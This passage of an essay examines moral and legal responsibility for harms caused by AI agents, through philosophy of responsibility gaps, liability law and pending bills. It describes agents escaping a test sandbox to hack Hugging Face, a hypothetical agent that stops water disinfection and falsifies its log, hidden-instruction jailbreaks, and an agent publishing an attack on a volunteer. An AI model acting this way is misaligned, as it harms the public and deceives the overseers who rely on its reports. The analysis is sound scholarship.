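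Defenders can get closer to such figures with several layers. If three layers each stop 99 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in a million gets through all three. But if each layer is an agent running on the same model, a disguise that fools the first may fool the others, and close to one attempt in a hundred could get through. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that an independent AI overseer screen what agents ask laboratories to make, but the protection this adds depends heavily on how independent the overseer is. Human approval, or a machine that rejects unsigned jobs, may catch fewer attempts than a clever overseer but add more protection, because it fails for different reasons.

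Slow physical work, which hinders an agent planning an attack, is also a further weakness in defending against a pathogen after its release. Agents might analyse the pathogen and propose a treatment within hours, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the treatment while the pathogen spread without anyone's help. Defensive agents are therefore likely to be most useful before a release, in screening orders and watching for early signs of an outbreak.

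Because there may be only days of warning, Bostrom suggests building surveillance in advance but not using it fully until a danger appears. He admits that even an idle system could make oppression easier. Hosted agents allow a milder version, since a company that already monitors them could add a rule against the new danger the same day. The rule would not cover agents running on downloaded models. For those, the remaining protection would be other people's control over whatever the agents still needed to obtain.

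## Who is morally responsible for what an agent does

Every defence against a dangerous agent depends on the people who train the agent, give it permissions or watch what it does. If an agent gets past the defences and does harm, some of these people may be to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was risking. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has no control over the crash. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled it doesn't know the risk, though a nurse who never reads labels can't use ignorance as an excuse.

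These conditions work well for ordinary machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If somebody burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible, because she knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has four steps.

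1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns as it works follows rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote, so some of its actions are beyond their foresight and control.
3. Neither of them therefore deserves blame for those actions.
4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

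The result is a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm but no human seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. This could happen even if the manufacturer built the lift perfectly, because learning by trial and error involves making errors. Matthias adds in a note that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without a proper warning.

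The second step fits AI agents fairly well. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before release, but agents keep notes from earlier jobs, and those that Shapira and colleagues tested could even rewrite their own operating instructions. Nobody can predict a neural network's behaviour by inspecting its weights, as Matthias stressed in 2004.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and blaming them for its choices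 would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander seems a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow agrees that commanders should be held responsible for existing weapons on this basis, but thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't suffer punishment. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

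Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. The comparison also exposes a weakness in his argument, because most people would blame a commander who sent a child to kill, even though the child might have chosen otherwise. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the child, not for the particular killing, but that is still a serious charge. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, and argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what these weapons do.

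### How much of a gap is there?

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the argument treats several problems as one. Matthias and Sparrow describe a gap in *culpability*, where nobody deserves blame. A gap in *moral accountability* opens when, for example, a doctor who relies on an AI system can't explain her diagnosis to the patient. A gap in *public accountability* opens when a government relies on a private company's system and citizens can't find out why it decided as it did. A gap in *active responsibility* opens when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Software that explains an AI system's output might help the doctor but would do little for an engineer who thinks safety is somebody else's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that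 large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a special problem. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs thinks those who warn of gaps have yet to explain clearly when they occur and why they would be so bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps occur, but compare them to the collapse of a bridge whose builders all took reasonable care, where nobody is to blame and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI systems.

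The strongest reply to Matthias's argument is that people can be to blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail if they knew what kind of harm they were risking. A drunk driver can't predict whether she will hit a pedestrian, or which one, but she is to blame if she does, because she chose to drive and knew the danger. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies know that chatbots make things up and that models struggle in situations unlike their training, so they have a duty to anticipate such failures, watch for them and respond. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly think that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road when he knows that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about engineers, who have less say in the decision.

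Matthias anticipated this reply. He objects in a note that a statistic, such as that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But the drunk driver also has only statistics to go on. The responsibility gap is then limited to cases in which people took a reasonable risk with reasonable precautions and were unlucky. Matthias accepts such cases elsewhere. He thinks that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

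What a developer can foresee also changes quickly. Before May 2026, OpenAI could perhaps have said that nobody expected an agent with a spreadsheet to attack a software store. After its staff learned in late June that agents were using that store as a message board, it was much harder for OpenAI to claim to be surprised by what followed in July.

### One harm, three agents

An invented case shows how the three kinds of agent differ. An AI agent runs the night shift at a waterworks. One night it stops disinfecting the water for six hours, and 300 people fall ill. A developer trained the model, and the water company, the operator, gave the agent control of the equipment. The engineer on duty is the user, who gives the agent its tasks.

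Suppose first that a stranger jailbroke the agent by hiding an instruction to stop disinfection in a supplier's delivery note. The stranger chose to attack and knew what the attack would do, so he deserves most of the blame. The developer couldn't have known about this note, but it knew that hidden instructions sometimes work, and it controlled how well the model resisted them. The company controlled whether outside text could reach an agent that runs a waterworks, and it could have read the public warnings. The engineer didn't know about the attack and couldn't have prevented it. If he had defeated the safeguards himself, he would be as much to blame as the stranger is.

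In the second version there is no stranger, and the engineer gives a bad instruction. He tells the agent to keep this month's spending on chemicals within budget, whatever it takes, when the budget has already run out. He controlled the wording and knew that water needs disinfecting, but through ordinary carelessness he didn't consider that the agent might stop disinfecting it. The company controlled whether one sentence typed at midnight could switch off disinfection, and it knows that tired people write careless sentences. The developer had some control over whether the model would query an order with such an obviously dangerous reading.

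In the third version the agent is misaligned. The engineer asks it to complete a maintenance checklist and tells it never to interrupt disinfection. A faulty sensor keeps one item from clearing, so the agent stops the disinfection to silence the sensor and records that the disinfection ran all night. The engineer gave a good instruction, and the false record kept him from noticing that the agent had broken it. Only the developer could have changed the model's tendency to cheat. The developer has known since the incidents of 2026 that agents sometimes break rules and falsify records to finish a task, though it couldn't know that this one would do so at a waterworks. The company could have installed a separate control that the agent could not change.

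This last version comes closest to a responsibility gap. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame if the developer had tested the model thoroughly and the company had installed a separate control that failed by bad luck on the same night. But if the company left out the control to save money, it deserves a good deal of blame. The company's responsibility changes least across the three versions, because in each it decided what the agent could switch off, and it didn't need to know why an agent might go wrong to see that one could.

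### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has turned this kind of tracing into a general framework. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), he argues that human choices shape an AI system from beginning to end. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher decides what the system should optimize. Hilbert divides these choices into five layers, which the table applies to the waterworks.

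| Layer | Who chooses | What they choose | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developer | What training rewards | Whether a finished checklist earns a reward even when the record is false |
| Training | Developer | Data, design and feedback | How well the model resists hidden instructions |
| Deployment | Company that puts the system to use | Purpose, audience and safeguards | Whether the agent can stop disinfection |
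| Instruction | User | The request | The order about the budget |
| Continuing care | Companies, after release | Monitoring and correction | Whether anybody checks the water independently |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused the harm, and how responsibility should be shared. The more specific a person's intention and the more foreseeable the harm, the more responsibility they bear. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* says that appearing in the chain is not enough to make someone responsible, and that one person's fault doesn't cancel another's. A user who deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards is to blame, but the company may be too if it ignored a known weakness in them.

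Hilbert compares building an AI system to raising a child, with the objective as the parents' basic choices and training as the child's schooling. Sparrow used nearly the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that parents stop being responsible once a child has left their care. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the developer still has the system in its care. An agent on a company's own servers remains in the company's care, because the company can watch it and switch it off. Once anybody can download a model's weights, the model is permanently out of its developer's care, and the developer's main responsibility is for the decision to release it.

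The framework is more convincing as a guide to finding who may be responsible than as proof that somebody always is. Hilbert writes that every output is attributable to earlier human choices, but a developer who chose to reward finished checklists did not choose to make 300 people ill. He accepts that responsibility weakens where nobody could foresee the result. If five people each controlled one layer, and none of them could have foreseen how their choices would combine, Matthias's responsibility gap could remain. Hilbert expects existing principles to suffice for most cases, but admits that it is still hard to divide responsibility when many people build one system, and to prove fault inside an opaque model.

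### A million small risks

A developer that releases agents in very large numbers can know that harm will occur without knowing where. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The company can therefore be certain that such users exist and has to prepare for them, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition.

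Catastrophes are different, because the most likely number of them is zero. Suppose a developer releases a million agents, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a billion people. The chance of a disaster is then about 0.1 per cent a year, so very likely none will happen for decades. The developer can still do wrong even if none ever does. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done wrong because she exposed people to a risk she had no right to impose, and a developer can do the same.

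It is harder to say when a risk is too large to impose. One answer from negligence law is the Learned Hand formula, which an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology applies to human oversight of AI. Under the formula, a person is careless if she leaves out a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Here, a 0.1 per cent chance of a billion deaths gives a million expected deaths a year. A filter that halved the chance would save half a million lives a year on average, which would justify almost any burden.

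An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing a billion people causes one expected death a year. People overlook this risk when they consider one agent at a time, because they round one in a billion down to zero. Nobody would let a company sell a household appliance if each unit killed one person a year on average.

Each person alive would have about a one-in-8,000 chance per year of dying in such a disaster. Many motorcyclists accept a higher risk, but they choose it and get the pleasure of riding, while many of the people endangered by the agents would never have used one. Matthias remarks that society as a whole may decide to use a risky technology because its benefits outweigh the risks, as with an AI system that diagnoses cancer in places without specialists. A developer that decides alone to release a million agents makes that decision for everyone else.

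Simpson and Müller propose that the makers of a technology should reduce both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. They think the best available design is good enough even if it sometimes fails. This is sensible for bridges, but much less so for a technology that might kill a billion people, because the developer can always choose not to release it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) recommends that choice for the most autonomous systems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that a standard of technical feasibility lets engineers decide how much danger other people should live with.

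The weak point of this argument is the probability it assumes. No realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate this low, and the total of 0.1 per cent assumes that the agents fail independently. Anybody could claim that a chemistry textbook has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a billion deaths, and by the same arithmetic its publisher would be to blame. Agents may also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research, and a fair comparison has to count those lives.

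Neither a developer in this position nor its critics can show whether its agents are safe, so it seems fair to judge the developer by what it did about that uncertainty. It could release a thousand agents before a million, keep them away from the few places where an error could be catastrophic, and stop when it sees a near-miss. A developer that does none of this because each agent is very unlikely to cause a disaster has done wrong, even if no disaster follows.

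### When many people each add a little

The risk may also come from many companies instead of one. Suppose a thousand companies skip the same safety check, each adding one in a million to the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, and one company's agent eventually causes the disaster. Most people would blame that company far more than the other 999, although all of them made the same choice with the same knowledge and differed only in luck. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can make a person more blameworthy. On either view, the other 999 were reckless, and none of them can claim that its contribution was trivial, because each added a thousand expected deaths a year.

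A company also doesn't become less to blame as more companies join in, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. If two caretakers each lock one of a theatre's two fire exits, and people die because both are locked, neither caretaker is only half to blame, though a court can still divide the damages between them.

Blame is harder to place when each contribution would be harmless alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car that depends on a driver, a manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other drivers and several public agencies. After a crash, each may have a decent excuse. They also mention pollution, where holding one person liable for her tiny share would make little sense, though others can still criticize her for it. At the waterworks, the developer might assume that the company will restrict what the agent can do, while the company assumes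 that the model would not stop disinfecting water.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 warning by co-author Helen Nissenbaum that handing important functions to computers was eroding accountability. Agents that delegate work may make the chain of responsibility much longer. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that when an agent spreads a task over thousands of subagents, no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

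The practical remedy is to decide in advance who must prevent the harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. If the waterworks names one person who must approve every permission the agent gets, she can't later say she thought the developer had taken care of it.

### Could the agent itself be to blame?

Some agents come close to meeting the two usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that at least one agent stayed out of it. The attackers seem to have had the relevant facts, and they could have acted differently. We would not excuse a human hacker who wrote down that an attack was wrong and then joined it.

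Sparrow refuses to blame machines because he thinks blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. He considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. In his view, none of these would count as punishment unless the robot's suffering mattered to us so much that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that a machine's suffering will ever matter to us that much. If it did, losing machines in battle would be as bad as losing soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them.

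The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up Sparrow's objection and looks for reasons to punish robots. One possible reason is deterrence. Arbel and colleagues think penalties that set back an agent's goals could change its behaviour, whether or not the agent suffered. But such a penalty is closer to a tax than to blame, because it could work even if the agent didn't deserve it. Similarly, a developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it after an incident, whether or not the model deserves it.

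The other side can also question whether the agents at Hugging Face met the conditions. They learned from human writing which acts people call unethical, and could have applied the word correctly without caring whether an act was unethical. An article on AIhub distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers use the word for a system that works without supervision, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant use it for a being that acts on moral principles it has reflected on and accepted. According to the article, no current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents they tested could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them, as a careful person must.

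A more practical worry is that people will blame agents to protect themselves. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a specialist in neurointensive care and bioethics, calls this "responsibility laundering" and opposes legal personhood for AI systems because of it. The article describes an agent that offered code to Matplotlib, a free programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib volunteer, turned the code down, the agent researched him and published an attack on him. Its owner later told Shambaugh anonymously that the bot had acted on its own, with little oversight. Even if an agent could deserve blame for such an attack, its owner would still deserve blame too, having decided how much oversight it would get.

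## Who is legally liable for what an agent does

Legal liability does not always match blame. A developer whose reckless release happens to hurt nobody may deserve blame but owe nothing, while the keeper of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage even if he built a good cage. Someone who is liable owes compensation in a civil case or faces punishment in a criminal one. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that nobody can sue, fine or jail an agent, so a victim has to find a person or company behind it and a legal rule that makes them liable.

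### The lawsuit that Hugging Face did not bring

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test. The breach looks like an ideal case for a court because, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the usual practical obstacles are missing. OpenAI has admitted that its models were the attackers, has publicly described how it weakened their safeguards, and can afford to pay.

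Hugging Face has not sued. According to Challenge.ma's *Quand l'IA commet une cyberattaque toute seule, qui est responsable légalement?*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a start-up of 200 people had neither the money nor the time to do so. He also insisted that such attacks are illegal and that companies whose mistakes lead to them should answer for it. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that he ruled out legal action only "at this time".

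His decision affects other people, because American judges develop much of the law of compensation by deciding cases. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the news agency AFP that the rules are largely unwritten, since no agent had escaped its sandbox and hacked strangers before. Courts have not had to work out what intent means in something that isn't human, and he doubts they are ready to find that an agent had it. McCabe likewise reported in October, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, that courts had yet to test fully how existing laws apply.

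Others could still bring the question to court. Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026) lists a breached company's employees, customers, and shareholders, as well as regulators. Three suits against OpenAI followed in the autumn. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and California sued in November. OpenAI is contesting the LASST suit and points out that it published a report on the incident, slowed development, and held back a model.

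### Negligence

Most lawyers expect a civil claim to rest on negligence. In October, Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained to congressional staff and others what a claimant must show (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The defendant must have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused the claimant an injury that the law recognizes.

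In the Hugging Face case, the failure of care is hard to prove. Weil thinks the best argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards. But he isn't sure this was unreasonable, because testing a less restricted model has benefits and OpenAI could judge only by what it knew then. The company had also given its models written rules against such conduct, trained them to follow those rules, and kept them in an isolated environment.

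Information that came out in August, after Weil wrote in July, helps a claimant considerably. An alert had led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board in late June, and they let the test continue. A jury could find that careless even if the original design of the test was reasonable. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, which comes close to conceding that the attack happened because those safeguards were missing. OpenAI could answer that the safeguards would have spoiled the measurement, but this doesn't explain why nobody stopped the test after the alert.

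American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Hugging Face might have to show that the agents damaged its property, not just that it had to pay for an investigation. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face users had left working credentials exposed on the internet. Many states' shared-fault rules let a court reduce an award when the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm, although Hugging Face would reply that its users, not the company, were careless.

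Foreseeability will be easier to prove in later cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not. He said that proving somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Hawthorne (2026), in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently warned that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions. Such warnings show that the companies foresaw the danger, but they also give the companies a defence. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the agent, then leaving one out didn't cause the harm. The claimant would have to argue that running the agent at all was unreasonable, which is much harder to persuade a jury of.

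Even a strong claim would be expensive to pursue. Weil observes that a claimant has to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model, when developers themselves cannot verify that a model is aligned. Weil also notes that the defendant holds most of the evidence.

### Product liability

Someone injured by a defective product can often recover damages from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Whether software counts as a product is less settled, but American courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

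These rules fit the Hugging Face breach poorly because they were developed for products that manufacturers sell. OpenAI had not sold the attacking agents to anyone. It was using its own unfinished equipment on its own premises, which is closer to a factory accident than to a defective consumer product. The rules fit ordinary commercial agents better, such as the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but someone still has to identify the defect. An agent that guesses wrongly once in ten thousand jobs may have no defect an engineer could identify, and may still make fewer mistakes than the person it replaced.

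The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate since September 2025, would settle part of this question. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains that it would create a federal product-liability claim for harm that AI systems cause. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a claimant could argue that the design was defective and a reasonable alternative was feasible, that the developer failed to warn, that it broke an express promise, or that it was strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. A court could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if that kind of harm ordinarily comes from one, which would help with opaque models. The bill would also apply to harm from before its enactment, which Mondaq thinks raises constitutional doubts about fairness.

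The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A court may order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. In deciding whether a product was defective, the court considers the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control.

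The directive would still not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. If an agent stopped disinfecting the town's water, a family that fell ill would have a much better claim than the waterworks. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who gives away a modified model would usually not be liable under it.

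### Principals, employees and instruments

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed him carefully. Under this rule, called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Weil argues that the rule doesn't extend to an AI agent, because the agent is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own, and so commits no legal wrong for which the company could be liable.

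The law firm Dickinson Wright describes the same law as bad for companies. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The firm reads this to mean that a company can't claim its agent acted on its own. Under contract law in nearly every state, an "electronic agent" can also bind a company to a deal that no human reviewed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice, and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

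Both accounts can be right, because they concern different kinds of case. A company that puts a chatbot on its website invites customers to rely on it, and it would be unfair to let the company keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. Hugging Face, by contrast, did not rely on anything OpenAI's agents told it. When a tool injures a stranger, its user is normally liable if she intended the injury or was careless. A carpenter whose hammer breaks through no fault of his own is usually not liable if the head hits someone. A claimant who calls the agent a tool would therefore normally still have to prove negligence.

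Weil also considers what would happen if legislators did give AI systems duties. He gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm at the door but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. He thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for what its agents did, because they were pursuing a high score, the goal OpenAI had given them. The company would probably not be liable if an agent did harm in pursuit of a goal the agent had picked up in training, because that would be more like the bouncer's attack on his rival.

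This would reward developers for the wrong thing, because the further an agent strayed from its assigned work, the less its developer would have to pay. Yet such an agent is the clearest case of an additional dangerous actor, and only the developer could have trained it differently. Even the Hugging Face case is less clear than it seemed in July. Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that these agents were no longer doing their assigned work.

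### Laws against hacking

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue if their losses are at least $5,000. California and other states have similar laws. These statutes describe almost exactly what the agents did, but the agents have no legal capacity to commit a crime, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in.

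Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning it was substantially certain that the crime would happen and built or prompted the system anyway. Several law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program intrudes without a human's direction. The nearest case is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose agents entered customers' private Amazon accounts on their behalf. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act. But those agents were doing what their users wanted, so the ruling gives little guidance on agents that act without a human's direction.

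The requirement of intent separates the kinds of agent much as the counterfactual criterion does. The GTG-1002 spies directed their agents at chosen targets and are as guilty as if they had typed every command. When an agent breaks into a system because of a vague instruction or a goal of its own, it may be that no human is guilty of hacking, unless someone discovers the intrusion and deliberately lets it continue. OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the last of them had lost access.

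At the October panel, speakers warned, with good reason, against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. Prison is for people who chose to do wrong or ignored an obvious danger, and engineers who could go to prison for any surprising result might stop running the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. But if a company can pursue the same ends through agents without criminal intent, the hacking laws will protect people less as agents take over more of the work.

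### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused an alleged harm autonomously. The bar applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, but only in civil cases.

The rule removes only the defense that an AI acted on its own, so it will matter most when a company has no better defense. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still argue that it took proper care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault. In a suit over Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have defended itself before a Californian jury just by saying that the agents were acting on their own. But it could have argued that no reasonable developer would have expected 700 agents to organize through a software store, and used the same facts as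 evidence about foreseeability.

Companies can also shift liability by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A stranger harmed by the agent has not agreed to those terms, so they can still sue the provider. The clause matters later, if the customer has paid the victim and wants the provider to contribute.

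Such a clause could leave the water company with the whole loss from the misaligned agent that stopped the disinfection to silence a faulty sensor, although only the developer could have corrected the model's tendency to cheat. A small town's waterworks also has no power to negotiate, though the clause can be defended because the operator decides what the agent may touch and a provider with a million customers can't inspect their equipment. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably restrict a developer's liability. It would also let a company that deployed a system leave a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, unless the company was itself at fault.

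### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to address the problem of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its two main rules. Operators would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer.

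A prosecutor would therefore no longer need to show that anybody wanted the break-in. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and it knew that its agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did so. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The same question makes negligence hard to prove, but here the penalty could include prison.

It is also unclear whether the rule for operators requires the operator or the agent to have been reckless. An agent can't easily be reckless in the legal sense, which normally means knowing about a danger and ignoring it. Hawley says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the bill means this, an operator who gave a coding agent sensible permissions would not be liable, but one who gave it access to everything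 might be.

In early November Dickinson Wright described the bill as a proposal and noted that no federal statute on agents' liability existed. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain under divided government.

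Other bills would make liability easier to apply. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports a House draft that would help people sue developers. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a bill that would have NIST write standards for identifying agents, so that companies can tell which agents are on their networks and who is behind them. Every other rule depends on this thin kind of identity. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not name the model responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, there might have been no one to sue. However, the bill would make the standards voluntary for most organizations.

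### Judging conduct without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI agents, and the people and companies that use them, by objective standards rather than search for a guilty mind. Courts already judge much human behaviour this way, asking, for example, what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. They also argue that a company should not owe a lower standard of care because it has replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

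In the Hugging Face case, a court could then compare the agents' conduct with that of a careful security tester, who would not have used strangers' credentials to enter a company outside the exercise. OpenAI would be liable where the agents fell short of that standard. The court would not have to decide what language models intend, a question on which experts may never agree.

It is hard to choose the standard for judging an agent's conduct. Judges and jurors know what to expect of a reasonable driver because they drive, but nobody has much experience of how a reasonable swarm of 1,200 agents behaves. If agents are held to the standard of a competent human, one that makes a single strange error in a million jobs and otherwise outperforms people will still fail on that occasion, so liability for its conduct is effectively strict. If they are instead compared with the average agent, every copy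 of a popular model could share a dangerous flaw and still count as normal. Objective standards are also harder to justify in criminal law, because many people would think it unjust to punish a company as if it had intended an act that it tried to prevent.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals order them to. They fear "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their principals but with no regard for the law, which would do things that human employees refuse to do for fear of prison. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents without having to make them legal persons or give them any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues think the requirement matters especially for agents that do the work of government officials.

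This could prevent harm that damages would only compensate for afterwards, and it covers jailbroken agents as well as misaligned ones. But it assumes that developers know how to make an agent obey. OpenAI's written rules already forbade conduct like the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents went ahead anyway. A legal duty adds little if the training fails. It would be more useful as a test that agents must pass before deployment, provided that good behaviour in the test carries over to real work. The tests of Astra in September give some reason to doubt that it does.

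### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence agents through money. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each official action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to a certain sum.

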